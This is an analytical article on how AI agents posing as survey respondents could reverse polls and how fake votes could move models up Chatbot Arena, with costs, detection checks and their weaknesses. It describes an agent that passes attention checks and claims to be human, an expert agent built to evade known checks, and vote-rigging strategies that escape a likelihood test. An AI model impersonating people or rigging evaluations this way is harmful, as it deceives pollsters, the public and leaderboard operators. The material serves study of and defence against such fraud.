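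Suppose 65 of 1,300 respondents are young and split evenly between Harris and Trump, and Harris leads by 4 points overall. If f fakes join the young group and all choose Trump, her lead falls by 10 × f/(65 + f) points. Forty-four fakes are enough to put Trump ahead, compared with 53 in an unweighted poll. Fakes in this group cannot move the lead by more than 10 points, however many there are.

The attacker also has to guess how the pollster will weight the data. Good Authority, a website about political science, weighted one 2024 poll in different defensible ways and got Harris leads ranging from 0.9 to 9 points. In a sample of 1,300, an attacker would need 12 fakes to reverse the smallest lead and 118 to reverse the largest. An attacker with 52 fakes might have far more than needed, or fewer than half the number needed.

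Weighting by party would not have neutralised Westwood's fakes. When he instructed the agent to favour the Republicans, it chose the Republican candidate for 2028 in 97% of trials, up from 38%, but still described itself as a Democrat in about three trials out of ten. A pollster with a good estimate of how many Democrats normally back Trump could notice such fakes. Among 52 of them, about 16 would claim to be Democrats voting for Trump. If the sample also contains 430 real Democrats, and 5% of them normally back Trump, the pollster would expect about 22 Democrats backing him, give or take 4.5, but would find 38.

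### The checks that the agent passed

Survey companies use trick questions to remove careless people and simple bots. Westwood tested his agent on 139 questions, usually 300 times each with a new invented persona each time, for 43,800 scored answers in total. The best-known result, a 99.8% pass rate, comes from the part of this work that used 20 standard attention checks. The agent answered each check 300 times and failed 10 of the 6,000 trials.

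| Kind of check | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Follow an instruction, or answer a question about a text | Passed 99.8% |
| Impossible claims | Having visited the moon, or living in an invented town | Never made one |
| Tasks too hard for most people | Solve an integral, or quote the Constitution exactly | Declined 97.7% |
| Direct challenge | Type 17 if human, or the first digits of pi if a language model | Typed 17 every time |

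The agent's imitation of people had flaws. It knew about 75% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person. On a questionnaire about the desire for chaos, it never agreed with two of the items. A single such answer wouldn't prove that a respondent was fake, but a few hundred would form a pattern.

A standard survey pays each respondent $1.50. If a survey company accepted 52 of these fakes, the attacker would spend $2.60 and earn $78, so even people with no interest in politics have a reason to send in fakes. Their fakes would also affect polls, because the agent chose the Democrat over the Republican by 56% to 38% when it had no partisan instruction. A hundred such fakes would give the Democrat a net gain of 18 votes.

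Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study*, an announcement by his university, states that Westwood tested every AI detection method in use and that all of them failed. That goes too far. To save time, he generated the answers for the main experiments directly, without having the agent fill in web pages. The 43,800 results therefore measure what the agent answers, and not how it types or moves through a survey. (He did show separately that it could enter answers on real survey pages.)

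### Checks that work better

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tried 12 checks on 211 people who took the survey in person and on several kinds of AI agent. Typing was the best way to tell the two apart. Some checks were useless because almost nobody failed them, human or AI. Others would have done harm because more than 16% of the real people failed them.

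Five checks separated the two groups well. One detects typing that is too fast, too even or otherwise unlike a person's. Another tests for knowledge or skills that few people have. Two contain instructions that software can read but people cannot see, and the last is reCAPTCHA, Google's tool for scoring how human a visitor's behaviour looks. The researchers flagged any respondent who failed at least one check. This caught all the commercial agents given only simple instructions, but also flagged 2.4% of the people. The researchers then ran the same survey on seven online platforms that supply paid respondents.

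| Source of respondents | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| In person | 211 | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 200 | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 105 | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 205 | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 76 | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 105 | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 102 | 19.6% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 100 | 41.0% |

A flag does not prove that an AI answered, since a real person at home may paste in text or look something up. A low flag rate does not rule out fakes either. Prolific's 6.0% is not significantly different from the in-person rate, and Zhang and colleagues describe the two as comparable. If the checks flagged all 52 fakes in the Marist example and 2.4% of the 1,297 real people, they would flag 83 of 1,349 respondents, or 6.2%. An audit of 200 people is too small to distinguish a clean platform from one with enough fakes to reverse a 4-point lead.

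A pollster who runs the checks on the poll itself could discard all 83 flagged respondents, which would remove every fake and only 31 real people, and put Harris back in front. This works as long as the attacker does not know the checks. Outside experts designed six agents without seeing the survey, and the checks caught them every time. A seventh expert, who knew all the checks and could rehearse against them, produced an agent that was never caught, although this expert did not try to get past reCAPTCHA.

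That agent cost $6.23 per survey, while the survey paid only $1, and it took 22.5 minutes, compared with about 8 for people. Zhang and colleagues think it unlikely that many such agents are going undetected, partly because running them would lose money. This argument is convincing for people who fake surveys to earn a living, but much weaker for someone who wants to change a poll, since 52 responses at that price cost $324. That attacker's bigger obstacle is finding out which checks the pollster will use, so Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep changing them.

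### How many are there already?

*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), a preprint funded by Prolific, reported lower numbers. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), Prolific's own detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In a trial, the detector had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. The responses flagged in the study were of poor quality, so the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

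Westwood, who declined an invitation to join the study, objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the answer and has not let outsiders test the detector. The study also used only participants with high approval ratings, so it may have missed the worst accounts. At the study's rate of one per cent, a 1,600-person poll would include 16 synthetic respondents, enough to reverse the closest of Westwood's seven polls if they all backed the trailing side. If they had the uninstructed agent's preferences, they would shift the lead by about three people.

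Other evidence is hard to interpret because it mixes fakes with real people who use AI. In a pilot study on Prolific, *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) found that 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question. Someone who has a chatbot write their answer spoils the data, but is still one participant with one vote. Not every fake needs AI, either. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that people abroad were filling in surveys for money and that Mechanical Turk worker IDs were being offered for sale on Facebook. A person who answers under several of those IDs is carrying out a Sybil attack by hand.

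Van der Stigchel and colleagues suggested, based on patterns in response times, that bots might already be present in one of their Prolific datasets. They later accepted, in *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, that those patterns were not sufficient evidence.

Some floods of fake responses are obvious. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey about foot care that researchers advertised through clinics and social media. They expected about 60 responses and received 32 in the first three weeks. In the fourth week the total jumped to 2,334, and most of the responses looked AI-generated. Fifty extra responses in a sample of 1,600 would not stand out this way.

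### Getting into the sample

The podiatry survey was open to anyone who found the link, but most polls are harder to enter. Many invite respondents from *opt-in panels*, pools of people who have signed up to take surveys for money. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey, which is all Westwood showed an agent could do, is much easier than staying in a panel undetected. The better panel companies follow each member over time, check their devices and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. An agent would need a credible history and would have to avoid behaving like the other fakes.

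PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. The reply's five authors include a Prolific employee and a former adviser to the company. They also complain that Westwood withheld his code. This is only partly true, because his article links to the code for generating and analysing the answers, and he withheld only the scripts that submit them to a survey site. Their main point is sound, though, and Westwood concedes in his article that an attacker would have to create accounts and then have the panel select them.

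As a rough calculation, suppose a pollster picks respondents at random from a panel with 100,000 honest members. To make up 3.9% of the poll, an attacker has to make up 3.9% of the panel, which takes about 4,000 fake accounts instead of 52. At 26 cents for each text-message verification, the accounts cost about $1,040, plus whatever it takes to pass the panel's other checks. The number of fakes needed grows with the size of the panel, not the sample, but the attacker can reuse the accounts in every poll that draws on the panel.

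Pollsters can limit the damage by using several panels. In early November 2024, HarrisX polled 12,515 registered voters in seven battleground states, all drawn from a deliberately wide variety of opt-in web panels. Its Nevada sample had 1,260 people, so a one-point lead there would have been about 13 people. If one panel supplied a tenth of that sample and 4% of the panel's members were fake, the fakes would make up only 0.4% of the sample, or about five people.

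*Randomly recruited panels* are open only to people who are invited. Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, picks home addresses at random from a nearly complete national list and mails invitations to them. In Pew's *Q&A* (2026), its methods chief, Courtney Kennedy, argues that this system makes large-scale fraud impossible. On opt-in sites, five bot accounts that each took 200 one-dollar surveys a day would earn $30,000 a month. A Pew panellist has only one account and takes fewer than two surveys a month, at an average of $11 each. Letting an AI answer them could therefore earn about $22 a month.

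The comparison of earnings does not apply to a political attacker, who would still be limited by the random draw. To receive 4% of the invitations, an attacker would have to control 4% of the country's addresses, more than five million homes. If nine out of ten ordinary recipients ignore the letter and the attacker answers every letter it receives, about half a million homes would be enough to supply 4% of the responses. Westwood agrees that polls recruited by address are probably immune.

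Kennedy does not claim that every poll needs random recruitment by post, which is slow and expensive. She notes that opt-in polls can give similar results on a question such as whether adults approve of the president. They do much worse on rare behaviours and beliefs, because people who rush through surveys for money tend to answer "yes". If 16 of 1,600 honest respondents (1%) hold an unusual belief, adding 32 careless or fake respondents who all say yes triples the figure to 3%. The same 32 could shift a candidate's lead by only 2 points.

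## Chatbot Arena: how many votes move a model up the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks AI models by asking the public which of two answers is better. It later became LMArena and, in January 2026, Arena. A high place on its leaderboard brings a company publicity, users and funding, so the company has a reason to want extra votes for its own model. Unlike a poll respondent, a visitor to Arena can vote many times, so researchers who study attacks on it count votes rather than voters.

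Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes across all its leaderboards for text, images, video, web development and more. The text leaderboard, which is the best known, had 5,781,909 votes on 339 models in April 2026, according to *Chatbot Arena Explained* (2026), a guide to the site by the chatbot vendor messengerbot.app. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives similar round figures for text and puts the code and search leaderboards at about 100,000 votes each.

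### From votes to scores

As Arena's *How It Works* explains, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site reveals the names only after the vote. (Visitors can also compare two named models of their choice, but Arena leaves those votes out of the public ranking.) Hiding the names makes it harder to vote for a favourite, although an attacker can often recognise a model from its replies.

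The site then fits a Bradley-Terry score to each model, counting a tie as half a win for each side. On the site's scale, a model with a 400-point lead has ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison, a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance, and a model with a 10-point lead has a 51.4% chance.

Because the site fits all the scores together, a vote between two models can change the rank of a third. Suppose A has beaten C in 51 of 100 comparisons, B has beaten C in 53 of 100, and nobody has compared A with B. B ranks above A because it has the better record against C. Four new votes for C over B leave B with 53 wins and 51 losses, a ratio of 1.039. A's ratio is still 51 to 49, or 1.041, so A overtakes B without appearing in any of the four new comparisons.

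Votes like these can also change A's own score. If C starts beating other models more often, C's score rises, and A's narrow lead over C then raises A's score too. But this effect nearly disappears when every pair of models has been compared about equally often, and A then gains places mainly because its rivals fall.

How far a vote moves a score depends on how many votes the model already has. Take a model that has won half of its n comparisons. If it gets v extra wins, spread over many opponents, its score rises by

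400 × log₁₀(1 + 2v/n).

A hundred extra wins raise the score of a model with 1,000 votes by about 32 points, one with 10,000 votes by 3.4 points and one with 100,000 votes by 0.35 points. By the same formula, a model with n votes needs about n × g/347 extra wins to close a small gap of g points.

### Three simulated attacks

Three research groups have simulated attacks by adding votes to old Chatbot Arena voting records. None of them changed the live leaderboard, and their main results assume that no account check stops the attacker.

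For *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Chatbot Arena's team and used 1,670,250 real votes. They distinguish votes from *interactions*. Every prompt the attacker submits is an interaction, but the attacker votes only when the target seems to be one of the two models answering. They assumed the attacker judges this correctly 95% of the time.

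| Target and starting place | Votes it already had | New place | Attacker's votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | 3rd | 2,367 | 144,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th | 47,703 | 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd | 20,071 | 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st | 14,514 | 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
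| Llama 13B, 129th | 2,443 | 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Moving Claude from fifth to first took only 3,127 votes, or 0.19% of the honest total, but the attacker needed 206,000 interactions, or 12% of that total, to cast them. The site chooses which models to pair, so the attacker has to go through many comparisons that don't include Claude. With 129 models and evenly random pairs, any one model appears in about one comparison out of 65.

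In the honest data, 477,322 users cast an average of 3.5 votes each. At that rate, it would take about 900 ordinary users to cast 3,127 votes, and about 59,000 to produce 206,000 interactions. The number of accounts an attacker would need depends on how much activity the site allows from each one.

Llama 13B was far easier to move because it had so few votes. Another 900 or so would have lifted it 50 places. ChatGPT-4o and Gemini show the same effect. Moving ChatGPT-4o below Gemini took 557 votes, and moving Gemini above ChatGPT-4o took 696, in each case just under 4% of the votes the model already had.

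The attacker in this simulation skipped more than 98% of the comparisons. Voting at random in them instead made little difference, with Claude reaching first place after 192,000 interactions.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) had their attacker vote in every comparison, including those without the target, for an answer that would help the target's ranking. They used about 1.7 million votes on 129 models and averaged the results over several targets, which started at about 92nd place. Their "votes" are what Huang and Nasr call interactions.

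| Comparisons | Places gained, voting only on the target | Places gained, voting on everything |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 5 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 13 | 22 |

In a further test, the target appeared in none of the new comparisons. Voting only on the target therefore had no effect, but voting on every comparison still raised it five or six places. Adding 100,000 honest votes during the attack reduced the target's gain by only about one place on average.

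Min and colleagues write that hundreds of new votes are enough to improve a model's ranking. Their results average roughly a thousand votes per place for the first five places, so hundreds could plausibly move a model up one place where scores are close, but not many places. When they repeated the experiment on 22 other models, many of them near the top, the average gain was only about two places. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini did not move.

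This attack also requires the attacker to recognise both models in a comparison, not just tell whether the target is one of them. Hiding the names in half of the comparisons reduced the gain from about ten places to between four and six.

Fleisig and colleagues used a smaller set of about 100,000 votes on 55 models. Many of the models could gain two or three places with fewer than 2,000 added votes. With 10,000 added votes (10% of the honest total, or about 9% of all votes after the addition), the most successful target climbed 20 places. Twenty-three of the 55 models could climb more than ten places, and every model below second place could gain at least one.

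To find the best vote, the attacker recalculated the scores for each comparison, which takes a lot of computing. A fixed rule that needs no recalculation moved a model up by at most 15 places, compared with 20 for the slower method. But the fixed rule worked better near the top, where it brought 15 models into the first five, one at a time, while the slower method brought in eight.

An attacker can get a similar effect with honest votes by asking only for things that the target model does well. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th when Fleisig and colleagues added Hungarian comparisons copied from real ones, so each added vote still reflected a real person's preference. As few as 500 such comparisons changed some models' ranks.

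The results are easier to compare if every comparison that the attacker has to go through is counted, with or without a vote.

| Study | Honest votes | Result | Comparisons | Relative to honest votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.67 million | Fifth to first | 206,000 | 12% |
| Huang, Nasr and colleagues | 1.67 million | Last, up four places | 24,000 | 1.4% |
| Min and colleagues | 1.7 million | Five places on average | 5,000 | 0.3% |
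| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Two or three places | under 2,000 | under 2% |
| Fleisig and colleagues | 100,000 | Up to 20 places | 10,000 | 10% |

No single percentage of fake votes applies to the whole leaderboard, because the target models started at different ranks and the share needed depends heavily on whether the attacker wants to move up a few places in the middle or reach first place.

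### Does a bigger leaderboard need more fake votes?

The square-root and proportional laws from the random-voter model also apply to Bradley-Terry scores. If two models with n votes each stay g points apart, the attacker needs about n × g/347 extra wins to close the gap, which is proportional to n. If the models are equally good, the gap is due only to chance and shrinks as votes accumulate. Without ties, it is typically about 390/√n points, and closing it takes about 1.1√n extra wins, or about 110 at 10,000 votes per model and 1,100 at a million.

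Fleisig and colleagues tested how the attack scales by varying their dataset from 25% to 200% of its original size, with the attacker controlling about 10% of the votes each time. The largest climb by any model was about the same at every size, for both ways of choosing votes. They concluded that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the dataset.

In the enlarged datasets, the number of votes an attacker needs was bound to grow in proportion to the total, because these datasets were made by resampling no more than about 100,000 real votes. If model C won 53% of its comparisons with model D in the original, it wins about 53% in the enlarged version too, so the gap between their scores stays about the same. Copying every vote would double the number of votes without changing any scores, and the attacker would need exactly twice as many. Resampling adds some random variation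 but has the same effect on average.

When a gap between two models is partly luck, new votes from real people would tend to shrink it, while resampling the old votes preserves it. Suppose two equally good models have 10,000 votes each and happen to be 4 points apart. If each collects a million real votes, the gap will probably shrink to about 0.4 points, and the attacker will need roughly 1,100 extra wins. If a researcher instead resamples the old votes up to a million per model, the gap stays close to 4 points and the attacker seems to need about 11,500.

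Shrinking the dataset is a fairer test, since a quarter of the real votes is a real, smaller sample, with more luck in it. If luck were responsible for most of the gaps, controlling 10% of the votes would have gained more places in the full dataset than in the quarter. The experiment did not show this for either voting attack. But it measured the largest climbs, of around 15 or 20 places. Luck typically separates two equally good models by only 6 or 7 points in a dataset of this size, while a climb of 20 places probably covers well over 100 points. Long climbs therefore ought to follow the proportional law, and the test says little about one or two places. (A trend that is not statistically significant can also hide a modest real one.)

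So the proportional law is plausible for the same models with more votes, but 2% of the votes will not necessarily move a model up two or three places on every leaderboard. In the data that Min and colleagues used, 2% is about 34,000 votes, and with 35,000 their main group of targets gained 16 or 17 places. Their choice of targets surely explains part of this larger gain. Another part is due to their leaderboard having 129 models instead of 55.

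### Crowded scores

In the simulation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 322 votes to move from fifth to fourth, another 2,045 to reach third, and only 760 more to reach first. It started almost level with the model in fourth, but there was a wide gap between fourth and third. An attacker's votes raise a model's score, and the number of places it gains depends on how many other models that increase takes it past.

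Fleisig and colleagues looked for what makes a model easy to move. For each model they counted how many others had scores up to 50 points higher, and called this the *Elo density*, after the chess rating system. Among 11 factors, density was by far the best predictor of how many places a model could gain through added votes. This is close to true by definition, because a model that rises 50 points passes everything that was within 50 points above it. (The 11 factors together explained 66% of the variation, which is less impressive than it sounds with only 55 models to fit.)

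Crowding matters because the site keeps adding models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists additions to one leaderboard or another on 22, 23 and 24 October 2026. A new model brings new votes, but it also takes a place in the ranking, often between two models that used to be adjacent. A rough calculation of the combined effect assumes that the models are always spread evenly over 400 points and share the votes equally, and that the attacker votes only on the target.

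| | Data in the 2025 studies | April 2026 | April 2026 votes, but still 129 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 1.67 million | 5.78 million | 5.78 million |
| Models | 129 | 339 | 129 |
| Votes per model | 25,900 | 34,100 | 89,600 |
| Gap between neighbours | 3.1 points | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Extra wins to gain one place | 230 | 120 | 800 |
| Comparisons to get those wins | 15,000 | 20,000 | 52,000 |

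In the simulation by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, gaining one place took about 10,000 interactions at the bottom of the table and 18,000 for Claude. The first column's estimate of 15,000 lies between these figures, so the calculation is at least in the right range.

Gaining a place now takes about half as many extra wins as before, because the number of models rose along with the number of votes. If only the votes had increased, it would take 3.5 times as many, as the proportional law predicts. Finding the target among 339 models takes the attacker only about a third more comparisons.

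Rising one place among 339 models is worth less than rising one among 129, and the crowding doesn't change how many comparisons a model needs to rise by a fixed number of points. In this calculation, a model needs about 170,000 comparisons to rise 10 points in April 2026, whether it has 129 rivals or 339, compared with 48,000 in the older data. The other new models therefore help an attacker who only wants to advertise a higher rank, but not one who wants to pass a rival that is really 10 points better.

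The gaps between models' scores are also very uneven. If several companies release models of nearly the same quality, the top scores will be close together whatever the average gap is, and it will take fewer fake votes to move a model into first place.

Adding new models can change the order of the existing ones, so an attacker who can enter models can raise a target's rank without fake voters. This is possible because each model has a single score, which cannot reflect that it may do unusually well against a particular opponent. If model A does better against model C than their scores predict, more comparisons between them raise A's score. Fleisig and colleagues found that including or leaving out one company's family of models could shift other models by up to four places relative to each other. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen model lifted one target by 15 places, though most targets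 gained between one and seven.

### Why two deleted votes are not the price of first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), by Huang, Shen and colleagues, reports a much smaller number. (This is a different Huang.) In an existing set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, deleting as few as two, or about 0.003%, would change the leader.

The top two models were both versions of GPT-4. In the two deleted votes, the second-place version had lost to Vicuna 13B and StripedHyena Nous 7B, which are much weaker models. Without those losses, it ranks first. One of the prompts asked for help packaging Python code, and the other asked for C++ projects to put on a student's CV.

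The researchers could search the finished dataset for the votes that mattered most and delete them, but an outsider cannot delete other people's votes. A vote's effect depends on the difference between the actual result and the one the scores predicted, so a surprising result moves a score much further than an expected one. Suppose GPT-4 had a 90% chance of beating each of the two weak models. Deleting one of those losses would then help it by 0.9 units, while adding a win over the same opponent would help by only 0.1. An attacker who adds votes would need 18 such wins to match the two deletions, or about four wins against models as strong as GPT-4.

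Four votes would still be very few, but the lead was so small that it could easily change without an attack. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the same model stayed first in only 77 trials out of 100. An attacker who gained first place with a handful of votes might well have lost it as soon as more honest votes came in. They would need far more votes to build a lead that could survive this ordinary variation.

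The researchers also tested how much the result depended on close competitors by removing them. Without the comparisons involving the second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 deletions. Without the models in second to fifth place, it took 63, still only 0.1% of the votes. In a separate set of 3,355 judgments from mostly graduate-student judges, using carefully chosen questions, it took 92 deletions, or 2.7%. Those judges may have been more consistent, but there were also only six models to rank, so the scores were further apart.

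The same fragility appears in rankings that don't rely on votes. Deleting 17 of 109,892 NBA games changed which team came first in a Bradley-Terry ranking.

A leaderboard can keep very small leads from deciding the order by ranking models by score ranges instead of exact scores. As Huang, Shen and colleagues describe, LMArena calculated a 95% confidence interval for each score and placed one model below another only if their intervals did not overlap. Two nearly equal models then share a place, so a few votes that reverse the order of their exact scores don't change the ranking. In the same dataset, changing which models shared first place took 29 deleted votes under this system, while changing the top model by exact score took two.

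### Models with few votes

A new model's score is the easiest to move because it has few votes. Companies can have Arena test unreleased models under code names, sometimes several versions at once. Arena keeps testing a model until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more, unless the company withdraws it first (Arena, 2026). An extra 100 wins raise a model's score by about 32 points if it has 1,000 votes, but by only about 1 point if it has 34,100, the average in April 2026.

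Getting those wins may also take fewer comparisons than usual, because the site can show new models more often to collect votes. After a model's public release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough new votes. Since July 2026, Arena has also published automatic ratings for use while human votes accumulate.

An early advantage shrinks unless the attacker keeps voting. If all votes stay in the calculation, 100 extra wins raise a model's score by 32 points at 1,000 votes but by only about 3 points at 10,000. To keep the 32-point gain, the attacker would have to add about 900 more wins.

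## Chatbot Arena: can the operator identify the accounts

The simulations that moved chatbots up the leaderboard assumed that no account check would stop the attacker. On a real site, thousands of votes from one account would stand out, and spreading them over many accounts costs money. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, by Huang, Nasr and colleagues, estimates the cost of such an attack and tests a way to identify the accounts behind it.

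### What an attack costs

Their formula counts *actions*, which can be votes or just prompts. If the attack takes N actions and the site allows m per account, the attacker needs N/m accounts, rounded up. The total cost is

⌈N/m⌉ × (price of an account) + N × (price of an action) + set-up cost.

The set-up cost is for training software to recognise the target model's answers. Huang, Nasr and colleagues assumed that this takes 50 answers from each of 30 models for every prompt, at about $2.20 a prompt. They used 200 prompts, so they estimated at most $440. If the site had no defences, one free account could do the rest at no further cost. They note that the real site always had some defences, including bot detection and a filter that discards votes when an answer gives away the model's name.

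The next table applies the formula to the 206,000 interactions that lifted Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first in the paper's simulation. All the prices except the $440 are invented. An account costs $1 if the site requires a login and nothing otherwise, and solving a CAPTCHA costs a fifth of a cent.

| Defences | Accounts | Cost of accounts | Cost of actions | Total with set-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
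| None | 1 | $0 | $0 | $440 |
| Login only | 1 | $1 | $0 | $441 |
| Limit of 100 actions per account, no login | 2,060 | $0 | $0 | $440 |
| Login and a limit of 100 | 2,060 | $2,060 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Login and a limit of 10 | 20,600 | $20,600 | $0 | $21,040 |
| Login, a limit of 10 and a CAPTCHA every time | 20,600 | $20,600 | $412 | $21,452 |

Requiring a login and setting a rate limit each give almost no protection alone. An attacker needs to buy only one account if there is no rate limit, and can open many for free if no login is required. With both in place, the attacker has to buy many accounts, and cutting the limit to a tenth raises their total cost tenfold.

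This assumes that the limit applies for the life of the account. If the limit is ten actions a day, an attacker can take 300 actions from each account over 30 days. They then need only 687 accounts, and the total cost falls from $21,040 to $1,127.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest setting the limit at a point in the distribution of honest users' activity, such as the median. A limit at the median would restrict almost half of the honest users, including all the most active ones. It would also be very low, since the average user in their data cast only 3.5 votes. Arena, by contrast, invites people in its *FAQ* to submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

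An attacker might keep each account at the average of 3.5 actions to avoid attention, even if the site allowed more. The attack would then need about 59,000 accounts. Verifying them by text message at 26 cents each would cost about $15,300, or less if some accounts shared a phone number. That is a lot of money for a hobbyist but not for an AI company.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues warn that requiring a login may also change how people use the site, because they would no longer be anonymous. The votes might then represent a different public.

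They also propose rejecting or down-weighting votes on prompts that someone has used before. If the attacker had to spend $2.20 on training for every new prompt, 206,000 prompts would cost about $453,000, far more than any total in the table. But the attacker may not have to retrain for each prompt. Min and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it identified the right model for nearly 80% of answers to prompts it had not seen in training. A company promoting its own model has an even easier task, because it can record everything the model writes.

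### Testing one account's votes

To catch fake accounts, Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a test of how surprising an account's votes would be if they came from an honest user. The operator first uses past votes to estimate how often honest users make each choice. It then multiplies the probabilities of the account's choices to get the *likelihood*, L, of the voting record. Since L becomes tiny after a few votes, the test uses T = −2 ln L, which is larger when the record is less likely.

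Suppose every comparison has a favourite, which honest users pick 70% of the time. A vote for the favourite adds 0.71 to T, and a vote for the underdog adds 2.41. An honest account with 20 votes picks the underdog six times on average, for an average T of 24.4. An account that picks the underdog in 12 of its 20 votes has a T of 34.6.

The operator simulates many honest accounts with the same number of votes to find out whether 34.6 is unusually high. The share of them with a T at least that high is the *p-value*. About 51 of 10,000 simulated accounts would reach 34.6, so the p-value is about 0.5%. Huang, Nasr and colleagues flag an account when its p-value is below 1%, so they would flag this one. With 11 underdog votes, the p-value would be 1.7% and the account would not be flagged.

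The chance of catching an attacker depends heavily on how many votes each account has cast. The figures below are for an attacker who votes at random in the same 70% example.

| Votes from the account | Underdog votes needed for a flag | Chance of flagging a random voter |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Cannot be flagged | 0% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% |
| 20 | 12 | 25% |
| 50 | 24 | 66% |
| 100 | 42 | 96% |

The test does not flag an account that picks the underdog in all three of its votes, because an honest user would do the same 2.7% of the time. A typical Arena user casts three or four votes, so the test gives almost no evidence of whether that user is honest.

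A stricter rate limit therefore forces the attacker to use more accounts but makes each one harder to recognise. With a limit of 10 votes, an attack of 200,000 random votes needs 20,000 accounts, and the test catches about 1,100 of them. With a limit of 100, the attack needs 2,000 accounts, and the test catches about 1,900.

The test also flags some honest accounts by chance. At a 1% threshold, it flags about one in a hundred, or about 1,000 out of 100,000. The number is somewhat lower in the 70% example because underdog votes come in whole numbers, so the p-value often skips over 1% instead of landing on it. If 100 fakes with 100 votes each were among these accounts, the operator's list would contain about 96 fakes and 1,000 real people.

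With a threshold of one in 100,000, the operator would expect at most about one false positive. But an account with 100 votes would then need 51 underdog votes to be flagged, and the test would catch only 46% of the random voters instead of 96%.

Honest users vote with different odds, but those calculations assume the odds are the same for all of them. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) separates three sources of poor votes: apathetic users who click at random, attackers who promote a model, and people who vote on open-ended questions according to personal taste. A bored visitor who casts 100 random votes looks the same as the random attacker in the table, so the test flags both 96% of the time. It could also flag someone with unusual taste. The operator may be happy to drop the bored visitor's votes, but a flag is weak evidence that the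 account is fake.

### Attackers who follow the ranking

In the experiments, the test detected attackers who always voted for the target and voted at random in comparisons without it. It failed when attackers used the public leaderboard to decide their votes in those other comparisons.

The test fails here because only improbable votes raise T, and votes that agree with the ranking are the most probable. The manipulated votes are too few to make up for this. The site chooses the pairs from 129 models, so an account with 100 votes would contain only one or two for the target.

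Huang, Nasr and colleagues tried to restore detection by having the operator add random noise to each model's score before publishing it and keep the true scores private. An attacker who imitates the published ranking then copies its errors, while honest users judge the answers themselves, so their votes still follow the true scores on average. For each account, the operator divides the probability of its votes under the published scores by their probability under the true scores. A high ratio suggests that the account is copying the leaderboard.

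This worked in simulation, and adding more noise caught more attackers. However, the added noise also moved models further from their correct ranks, which is a serious drawback for a site whose purpose is to publish a ranking.

A rough calculation suggests that the noise would have to be large to identify an account. Suppose two models are equally good, but the published scores put one 50 points ahead. An attacker who copies the published odds picks that model 57% of the time instead of 50%. The operator would typically need about 450 votes on such pairs before the evidence favors an attacker by 100 to one. If 339 models are spread evenly over 400 points, as in the earlier estimate for April 2026, an error of 50 points moves a model past about 40 others. Noise small enough to leave the order mostly intact would give the operator almost no evidence from a single account.

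Secret scores also conflict with letting outsiders check the ranking. In an older version of its rules, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the operator said that from July 2025 it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard so others could reproduce it. Anyone with all the votes could calculate the true scores and ignore the noise. In the current version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the operator promises only a fraction of the data but still says anyone can audit the leaderboard. Neither document mentions adding noise to the scores.

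### Other ways to filter votes

Min and colleagues tested three defences on past votes. The simplest looks for users who give the same non-answer, such as abstaining, in consecutive comparisons. In their demonstration, the site discarded such a user's next 200 votes. Even when the site acted only after 100 repetitions, this removed about 80% of the places gained by an attacker who abstained whenever the target was absent.

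The rule can wait 100 comparisons and still catch attackers because the target appears so rarely. With 129 models and evenly random pairs, about one in five gaps between the target's appearances lasts at least 100 comparisons. The rule does little harm to honest people, since someone who chats 100 times without voting loses nothing when the site stops counting their votes. But it only catches attackers who abstain or declare a tie whenever the target is absent, and an attacker who votes at random in those comparisons avoids it.

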